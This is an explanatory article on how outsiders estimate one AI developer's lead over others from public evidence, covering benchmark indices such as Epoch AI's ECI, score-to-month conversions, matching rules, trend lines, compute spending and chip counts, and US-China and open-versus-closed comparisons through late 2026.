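# Measuring how far ahead one AI developer is using public indicators

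## What a lead is and which public signals bear on it

An AI developer's lead is the time between that developer reaching a level of capability and another developer reaching the same level. The term is used mostly for frontier developers, the companies whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Their models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and code and can then answer questions, write software or do longer pieces of work. These companies do not publish how far ahead or behind they are, so outsiders estimate it from test results, spending, job advertisements and other public information.

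As of December 2026, the frontier developers are Anthropic (whose current public model is Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). The closest followers are mostly Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 368 points against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Amazon's Ergo.

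Developers have newer models than the ones they have released. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) pointed out three points at the end of a chart that Anthropic published on 4 December. They represent internal models from August, September and November, all still unreleased. OpenAI had included an unreleased November model in a similar chart on 22 November. Labs rarely share this kind of data, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Even evaluators with inside access can share little of what they see. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help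 other developers speed up.

### Months and points

Most public evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities, and models eventually solve nearly all of its tasks, so analysts combine many benchmarks into an index. Artificial Analysis publishes several indices, and the research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that it fits statistically to results from many benchmarks.

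The score gap is the difference in points between two developers on the same date, and it is easily mistaken for a lead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the top Chinese and American models at around 3 percent, but readers can't convert that into months without knowing how fast scores rise on the scale used. The same number of points can also represent different amounts of time on different scales. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis rescaled four older benchmarks so that the best result of their era equals 100. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 39.9 on that scale, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Models with downloadable weights took until July 2024 to close that 36-point gap. On the Progress Index, by contrast, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Fable 5.2 by 31 points in December 2026, but an Anthropic model had first reached Kimi's score only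 three months earlier.

An invented example separates the quantities. Two developers release models on these dates:

| Date | Leader's best score | Follower's best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 150 | below 150 |
| 1 May | 155 | 150 |
| 1 September | 160 | 150 |
| 1 October | 160 | 155 |

On 1 October the score gap is five points. The backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now, is five months, because the leader reached 155 on 1 May. The forward-looking gap, meaning how long after the leader the follower will reach the leader's current capability, is still unknown because the follower has not reached 160. It will be more than one month, since the leader reached 160 on 1 September. If the follower gains another five points in the next five months, it will reach 160 on 1 March, six months after the leader, but a new method or a shortage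 of chips could make this forecast wrong.

Published forecasts of this sort have been wrong. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend in the lag between downloadable and proprietary models to zero, which put parity on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index from the same firm.

Once a follower catches up, the forward-looking gap can be measured, and the analyst has to decide which date to assign it to. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same score thresholds on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, assigns this gap to January 2025, when it closed. Assigning it to September 2024 would be equally accurate for that pair, but charting every gap by the leader's release date would distort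 the results for recent months. Gaps that are still open have no final length yet, so the chart would include only those that closed quickly and would make followers look closer than they are.

The backward-looking gap also changes from day to day. In the example, the follower's best score on 30 September is still 150, which the leader had reached nine months earlier, and one release cuts the gap to five months overnight. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Measuring the gap on the day of release will therefore make a follower look closer to the leader than averaging it over all days.

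### Brackets and trend lines

The invented scores match exactly, but real ones almost never do. Suppose the follower's October model had scored 157, and the leader had gone from 155 in May to 160 in September with no release in between. The gap would then be between one month, measured from the leader's September model, and five months, measured from its May model. Interpolating gives about three and a half months, assuming the leader's capability rose evenly between releases. Another method is to fit a trend line to each developer's scores over a longer period and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

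In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, to estimate how far China trailed the United States. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI estimate of 155.5 fell between the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, which implied a gap of 4.37 to 5.29 months. Using trend lines, the analyst estimated 6.08 months. The analyst also estimated a forward-looking gap by extending the Chinese trend line to the level of Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had launched in April. On that trend, Chinese models would match it in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, with an uncertainty band from under nine months to over fourteen.

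The two backward-looking figures differ because a bracket stays close to observed releases, so a single strong model can shrink it at once, while a trend line moves little when one model arrives. The trend line therefore filters out luck, but it also hides a real change of pace until several more models confirm it. The two figures were even further apart on the Artificial Analysis index, where the bracket was 1.22 to 1.61 months and the trend lines gave 2.89 months. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing, but concedes that they could disadvantage Kimi K3.

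The fitted line is less reliable for single companies because it rests on fewer models. In scaling01's fit, Anthropic gained 25 ECI points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18.1 without it. The Mythos score was an estimate that scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

The size of a lead also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI compared downloadable with proprietary models for January to May 2026, resampling its benchmark data many times to allow for uncertainty in the scores. It counted a downloadable model as level with an older proprietary one if the downloadable model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resampled datasets. That rule gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the downloadable model to have the strictly higher estimate would have given six. The average score gap over the same period was eight points, and Epoch AI estimates that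 the frontier rises 14 points a year, so dividing the gap by that rate gives a lag of almost seven months. A published lag therefore means little until the rule behind it is clear, and differences of a month or two between sources may come from method alone.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

The definition of a lead applies to two companies, but most published estimates compare groups, commonly open-weight models with closed ones or China with the United States. The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes this from full open source, which also includes the training data and code. A closed model such as Claude or GPT stays on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through an online service.

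Comparing open with closed models resembles comparing Chinese with American ones because, as Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while frontier American models are closed. They are still separate questions. Amazon's Ergo is open-weight and American, and Raschka put it 177 days behind the closed frontier when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max only as a closed service. Restricting *How far behind are open models?* to Chinese models leaves its results almost the same back to July 2024, but the Chinese gap is notably larger before that because Meta's Llama was the strongest open-weight family.

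Epoch AI's figures show how easily the gap between countries can be confused with the gap between open and closed models. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. Over nearly the same years, it found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months. The two estimates used different matching rules, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

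News reports often substitute one comparison for another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported this as a gap between Chinese open-weight models and American frontier models.

Neither comparison measures the distance between two frontier developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are on the same side of both. Epoch AI's ECI scores for late April 2026 were 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The uncertainty ranges are about eleven points wide and overlap heavily, so the scores are not enough to rank the three companies, let alone measure a lead in months.

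A gap between groups can also mislead about a company that is not at the front of its group. If the best American model is seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, an American company two months behind its own country's leader is only about five months ahead of the Chinese leader. A company in the leading country can even be behind the other country's models. On the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on nearly the same trajectory and Google already behind the Chinese models, which the country-level gap would not have shown. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability, so the result may not mean that Google is behind in general capability.

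### The public signals

Test scores are the most direct evidence of a released model's capability, but they come late. Other signals appear earlier but are less closely tied to capability.

| Signal | What an outsider observes | When it appears relative to the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and release dates | How public models perform on common tests, and when each became available | After it: days to months after release, which itself comes after the model exists |
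| Compute and spending | Chips, data centres, and money for training and running models | Often months or years before it, though exact figures may come out later |
| Hiring | Job postings, and researchers moving between companies | Usually before it, by an uncertain interval |
| Publications | Methods and results that a company chooses to disclose | Usually after it, and sometimes never |
| Market prices | What investors and bettors expect of a company or its next model | Before or after it, as news and rumours spread |
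| Signs of unreleased models | Company statements, internal test results, staff remarks | Between the model's existence and its release |

Compute, the computing capacity available to a developer, is the clearest of the early signals. It limits how many experiments a company can run and how large a model it can train. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI also notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute, so a tenfold advantage in spending does not correspond to a lead of any fixed number of months.

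Hiring is harder to interpret because a job posting shows only a plan, which may fail. Analysts still use it. Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, spent part of the conversation on what job postings reveal about Chinese labs.

Signs of unreleased models can correct the dates used to measure the time gap between developers. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and it launched on 7 April. An analyst who dates the capability by the launch, as scaling01 did for lack of better information, may place it six weeks late. Followers also have release delays, so correcting for both delays changes the estimated lead only by the difference between them.

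The most revealing recent disclosures concern pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using the measure to compare developers and acknowledged that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A strict comparison is not yet possible because OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase. Pachocki himself names the difficulty of comparing labs as one of the measure's problems, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of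 limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

### What turns on the answer

A company that believes it is a year ahead can spend some of that year on safety testing and still be first, but it has reason to hurry if it believes a rival is level with it. Estimates of a lead also matter for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development, alone or by agreement, to leave time for safety work. Companies that slow down want to know whether anyone outside the arrangement could overtake them, and governments face a similar question when they decide how tightly to control exports of advanced chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing down, and offers figures that include how the company divides its compute.

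Analysts hold four main views about these signals. Some think scores and release dates measure the lead, and that what remains is to build better indexes and matching rules. Others think compute and spending are a better guide because they determine what a company can do next. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) took this view, expecting China to match American models within the year but the United States to keep its advantage in total computing capacity. A third group objects that the leader's best models are not public, so comparing released models can miss the real gap. A fourth group thinks today's gap is the wrong thing to measure. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose asking what the gap would become if American companies slowed down, since part of China's progress draws on American models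 and chips.

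## The view that scores and release dates measure the lead

A lead matters because of what the leader's model can do, and test scores measure that more directly than spending or job advertisements do. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, has an ECI score of 161.7. Anthropic first passed that score on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. OpenAI was therefore 47 days ahead of Anthropic at that level of capability.

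The calculation requires no guesses about how either company trained its model or what it spent. Outsiders can run the same tests on both models, and they know the release dates exactly. Spending and staff help a company only by producing better models, so on this view a company that spends ten times as much as a rival for the same score has no lead. It is hard to tell when two models are equally capable. The uncertainty ranges of GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 overlap almost entirely, so Anthropic may not have caught up in June.

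### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

Most models of 2023 would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough to separate the models of 2026. The ECI addresses this problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a very simple form of the method, in which a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability except near the bottom and top of the benchmark's range.

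As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the index has one unknown number for each model, its capability, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is a logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope_b × (capability_m − difficulty_b)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. The expected score rises with capability, and the slope determines how quickly it changes around the halfway point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

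| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An analyst can also use the formula to infer a model's capability from its score. A score of 72 percent on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 150. If luck had raised that score to 77 percent, the implied capability would be a little over one point higher. On WeirdML, a lucky gain of the same size, from 59 to 64 percent, would raise the implied capability by more than two and a half points. ARC-AGI therefore gives a more precise estimate for models whose capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, but it is useful over a much narrower range.

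Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that make a large table of observed scores likely. It can link old tests to new ones when some models have taken both. If a group of models took both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, so Epoch AI can compare a model that took only the easy one with a model that took only the hard one. Real scores scatter around the expected ones, so the method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the mean as the ECI score, along with an interval that has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

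A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10 and 90 percent to enter the index, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of how capable it is. The table contains no release dates, company names or compute figures, so any regular pattern in when scores rise is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match wouldn't change them either. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

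An ECI score means nothing on its own, but equal differences between scores are supposed to represent equal gains anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a model eight points ahead of another could handle tasks about three times as long.

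### From points to months

The frontier on this scale is the highest score available on each date. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the frontier has since risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. It estimated the faster rate by fitting a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

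At 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days, so an analyst can convert any score to a date. The trend line passes 150 in early August 2025, so a model that scores 150 is as capable as a typical frontier model of that month, whichever company made it and whenever it came out.

Record-setting models do not fall exactly on the line. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a new record on 9 June 2026 ran from 158.9 to 166.9, or from about two and a half months behind the line to four months ahead of it. The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Eight points equal about seven months at the newer rate but about sixteen at the older one, so the lead in months can change a lot while the gap in points stays the same.

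### Open-weight models against closed ones

Epoch AI has twice used the index to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2025, it plotted each group's record score since January 2023 and measured how much later open models reached the scores that both groups had reached. The delay averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The gap in scores averaged 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months late, while Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and open models did not fall behind again until o1-mini came out.

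*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the estimate with a different procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11. The four-month average is not good evidence that the lag had grown since the earlier study, because it is well inside that study's interval and the two studies' averages cover different periods.

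"Not significantly better" refers to Epoch AI's rule that a model matches its rival if it wins in at least 5 percent of the resampled datasets. This rule shortens the average lag from six months to four. A comparison between two closed developers shows why some tolerance is necessary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, 0.03 points below GPT-5. A rule requiring an equal or higher score would date Anthropic's catch-up to February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, six months after GPT-5. A tolerant rule would date it to November, 3.6 months after GPT-5. But the 5 percent threshold is generous to followers, because a model can count as level even when its rival wins in 95 percent of the resampled datasets.

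The rule also explains most of the difference between the four-month lag and the almost seven months that the score gap implies at the trend rate. Even 7 points, the low end of the gap's interval, would take six months at that rate. The tolerance accounts for two of the three missing months, and the frontier's uneven rise can account for the rest. This unevenness is visible on a single day. On 30 April 2026, the best open-weight model in the data for that study was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4.

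| Method | Calculation for 30 April 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap divided by trend | 7.8 points at 14 points a year | 6.6 months |
| Strict match | Gemini 3 Pro took the frontier past 151.6 on 18 November 2025 | 5.4 months |
| Tolerant match, if Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro took the frontier past Gemini 3 Pro on 11 December 2025 | 4.6 months |

The strict match gives a shorter time than the division because the frontier moves in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost two points above Kimi K2.6's 151.6, and the strict match counts from Gemini 3 Pro's release, although Google or another developer may have had a model at exactly 151.6 some weeks earlier. At the trend rate, a gain of that size takes about seven weeks, which is enough to account for the whole difference.

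Dividing the gap in points by the trend can also give a shorter lead than counting from the date the frontier passed the trailing model's score. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla put Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, five ECI points behind the leader, which converts to a little over four months. The frontier had passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, almost six months earlier. The leader's score had barely risen since April, so the gap in points stayed small while the gap in time kept growing. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166 according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap in points jumped to almost nine, or more than seven months by division, but the date the frontier passed Kimi K3 was still 5 March.

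The matching method is more informative for comparing companies because it shows which company reached the score and when. By strict matching on 30 April, Moonshot was 5.4 months behind Google, 4.6 behind OpenAI and 2.8 behind Anthropic, whose first model above 151.6 was Opus 4.6 in February. A lag behind "the frontier" is measured from the first company to reach the score, so the lag behind any other company is the same or shorter. Edwards and Emberson think their average may understate the true gap between open and closed models, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

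### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Moonshot, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results from 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old and GPT-5.6 Sol was one week old, so these results on their own suggest that Moonshot was barely behind. scaling01 objected that Moonshot's selection was weighted heavily towards vision and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools, and contained no serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

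An index reduces the influence of one company's choice of tests, but the index's maker also has to make choices. Artificial Analysis chooses how much weight each test gets in its Intelligence Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Agentic tasks and short programming problems account for 58 percent of the total. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 on both this index and the ECI, using the method that gives a bracket and the method that gives a trend estimate.

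| | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Closest American frontier model below Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8, 49 days older | GPT-5.3-Codex, 161 days older |
| Closest American frontier model above it | Claude Fable 5, 37 days older | GPT-5.4 Pro, 133 days older |
| Lag by bracket | 1.22 to 1.61 months | 4.37 to 5.29 months |
| Distance between Chinese and American trend lines | 2.89 months | 6.08 months |

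Kimi K3 had no official ECI score at the time. scaling01 first estimated one at 158.3 by converting the model's Artificial Analysis score, using the close statistical relationship between the two indexes. Early benchmark results then gave a direct estimate of 155.5. Epoch AI's September data give 157.3, which is still between the same two OpenAI models. Interpolating between those models now gives a lag of just under five months, compared with scaling01's estimate of 5.27 months.

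The indexes differ little on how Kimi K3 compares with Opus 4.8, since the two models are only 0.4 points apart on the ECI, but they differ on when any company first reached that level. OpenAI reached it in March with GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI, while no American model reached it before Fable 5 in June on the Artificial Analysis index. Much of the three-month difference between the indexes' estimates of the Chinese lag therefore comes from how they rate American models from the spring against one another. Those ratings matter at least as much when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic.

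Other releases show whether one index always produces shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index to measure the lags of 23 models that each set a record among open-weight models. The lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. Raschka used the same firm's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, whereas the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. Both measured each lag from the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score, and the same rule works with Epoch AI's September data.

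| Open-weight model | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days (Progress Index) | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days (Progress Index) | 34 days |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months (Intelligence Index) | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 37 days (Intelligence Index), 95 days (Progress Index) | 133 days |

Llama's two figures differ only because it scored 0.17 ECI points more than GPT-4o, which is a very small difference in capability. If it had scored slightly less than GPT-4o, its ECI lag would also have been 71 days. The figures for the other three models differ more substantially. DeepSeek-R1 was closer to the frontier on the ECI, while the two models from 2026 were closer on the Artificial Analysis indexes. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this change would make sense if recent Chinese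 models were strongest at the programming and agentic tasks that dominate the Intelligence Index.

scaling01 considers the ECI the better measure of general capability because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the data and needs no hand-picked weights. That is a good reason to prefer it for measuring a lead. The advantage of the Artificial Analysis index is speed, since it had a score for Kimi K3 within a day, when the ECI still depended on partial results.

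### Months behind the trend, company by company

The frontier trend makes it possible to put every developer on one calendar. The analyst takes a company's best public score, finds the date on which the trend line passed that score, and counts the months since. Applied to Epoch AI's data for 13 August 2026, when the extended line stood at 164.5, the method gives these results:

| Company | Best model | ECI | Months behind trend | Range from the score's uncertainty |
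|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 ahead to 4.4 behind |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 ahead to 4.7 behind |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 6.1 | 4.0 to 8.2 behind |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 to 7.9 behind |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.8 | 5.2 to 8.4 behind |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 7.0 | 5.3 to 8.5 behind |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7.9 | 6.2 to 9.3 behind |
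| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.9 | 5.7 to 9.4 behind |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 8.9 to 12.1 behind |

Even the leader is behind the trend line here, because the line kept rising while no company set a record after 9 June. A company's position can also change abruptly. On 8 June Anthropic was about three and a half months behind, and the next day the release of Fable 5 put it two weeks ahead. The ranges are too wide to rank Anthropic against OpenAI, or to rank the six companies from Moonshot to Meta against one another. The data do support the broader finding that two companies were well ahead of the rest.

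Subtracting one company's figure from another's gives Anthropic a lead of 4.5 months over Google. Matching scores directly gives only 2.5 months, since Anthropic first passed Google's 157.1 with Opus 4.8 on 28 May. The subtraction gives a larger lead because Anthropic gained almost five points between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. At the trend rate, a gain that size takes four months, but the two releases were twelve days apart. OpenAI had passed Google's score on 5 March, so matching puts Google 5.3 months behind OpenAI, further than it was behind Anthropic, although Anthropic's best score was higher than OpenAI's.

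The match shows how long ago a rival reached Google's current level, while the difference in trend months estimates how long Google would need to reach the rival's current level if it improved at the frontier's average speed. At that speed, Google would have matched Fable 5 in late December. According to Mantell and Stewart, its Gemini 4 Argon had already reached 166 by 23 October, so Google reached that level at least two months sooner than the trend implied and no more than four and a half months after Anthropic.

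Revisions to the index can change the measured gap between companies as much as new models do. In the data behind the May study, GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.7 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, equivalent to a little over two months. In the September data, the same two models were 7.1 points apart, or six months. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive and warns that scores may shift slightly even for models whose own results have not changed. Although a shift of a point or two in each score is small compared with the published uncertainty, it is large relative to one frontier developer's lead over another.

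### Estimates from late 2026

The most recent estimate compares open-weight with closed models on the Progress Index. Raschka found that several flagship open-weight releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch. The lags on 3 December 2026 were within that range, at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

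Anthropic made the matching closed model in both cases, so the figures are also Anthropic's leads over Moonshot and Amazon on this index. They do not measure OpenAI's or Google's leads over the two companies, which can only be the same or shorter. Raschka concludes that the best Chinese and American open-weight models are about three months apart, which is the difference between the two lags. Moonshot's lead over Amazon could be much shorter. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published Ergo's on 1 December. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first Moonshot model to reach Ergo's score, Moonshot led by 27 days.

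A general index can conceal a longer lag in a particular field. Epoch AI also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. A government worried about hacking would find that figure more useful than Raschka's three months.

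The order at the top among the frontier developers changed within weeks. On 23 October Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, while Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1 and closer to the frontier than any Google model since February. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, which was above the trend from before GPT-6 Astra. That trend was at about 168 that week and would not have reached 174 until April 2027.

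When scores at the frontier rise faster, each point of lead represents less time. If Argon was still Google's best model on 11 November, Google was eight points behind Anthropic, or almost seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. But Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, had the same score as Argon, so Anthropic had gained those eight points in at most 71 days.

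## The view that compute and spending predict the lead

Outsiders could not measure Anthropic's eight-point gain of autumn 2026 until Fable 5.2 came out. Before a developer can make a gain like that, it has to buy or rent chips, and someone has to install and power them. Outsiders can often see part of this process months or years in advance. On this view, the developer with the most compute today will probably have the best model later.

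Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, presents the argument in full. Models have improved as compute grew for more than a decade, and most of the gains came from using more of it. Better algorithms help too, but researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce them, and a better algorithm multiplies what a company can do with the compute it already has. A company with more chips should therefore also make more discoveries. Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as AI models do more of the research.

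Anthropic thinks American developers could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese ones if the US government tightened its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. It puts the existing lead at several months or more. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and is campaigning for these policies, so its forecast is not neutral.

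Epoch AI's spending comparison is between companies. The finding that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined rests on these figures from Epoch AI:

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
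| Total | $6.8 billion | $180 million | $192 million |

The spending figures cover different periods. If the two Chinese companies kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year, they spent about $624 million together, and Anthropic spent eleven times as much. If their spending was rising, the true ratio could be a little under ten. The ratio for research and training alone is about seven, and it is more relevant to who will have the better model. The Chinese figures come from the companies' stock market listing documents, while Anthropic's come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. The comparison also leaves out Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

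Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. A company with a tenth of the compute can use it more efficiently, but Epoch AI doubts this would make up the difference.

### How outsiders count chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud providers, so they have no public chip inventory. Analysts instead estimate their computing power from electricity, bills, chip sales or buildings, and convert the estimates into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and a chip with twice that peak counts as two H100-equivalents.

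The firmest estimate of OpenAI's compute comes from its power capacity, which the company disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier. It then divides the added power by the power each type of chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. The result for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

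An analyst can check the electricity estimate against cloud spending by estimating how fast a company was spending on a given date and dividing by the price of running one chip for a year. Anthropic was spending about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes it paid $1.95 an hour for an H100-equivalent. A year has 8,760 hours, so one chip cost about $17,100 a year and Anthropic had around 209,000. The same method gives OpenAI 1.64 million at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from electricity. OpenAI's estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from electricity.

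Estimates based on spending and on power capacity differ most on Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI, which is the comparison that matters for measuring a lead. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but its power capacity at the end of the year was about three quarters of OpenAI's. The capacity figure comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so Epoch AI gives it a wider margin of error. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and may pay less for the Amazon and Google chips it uses.

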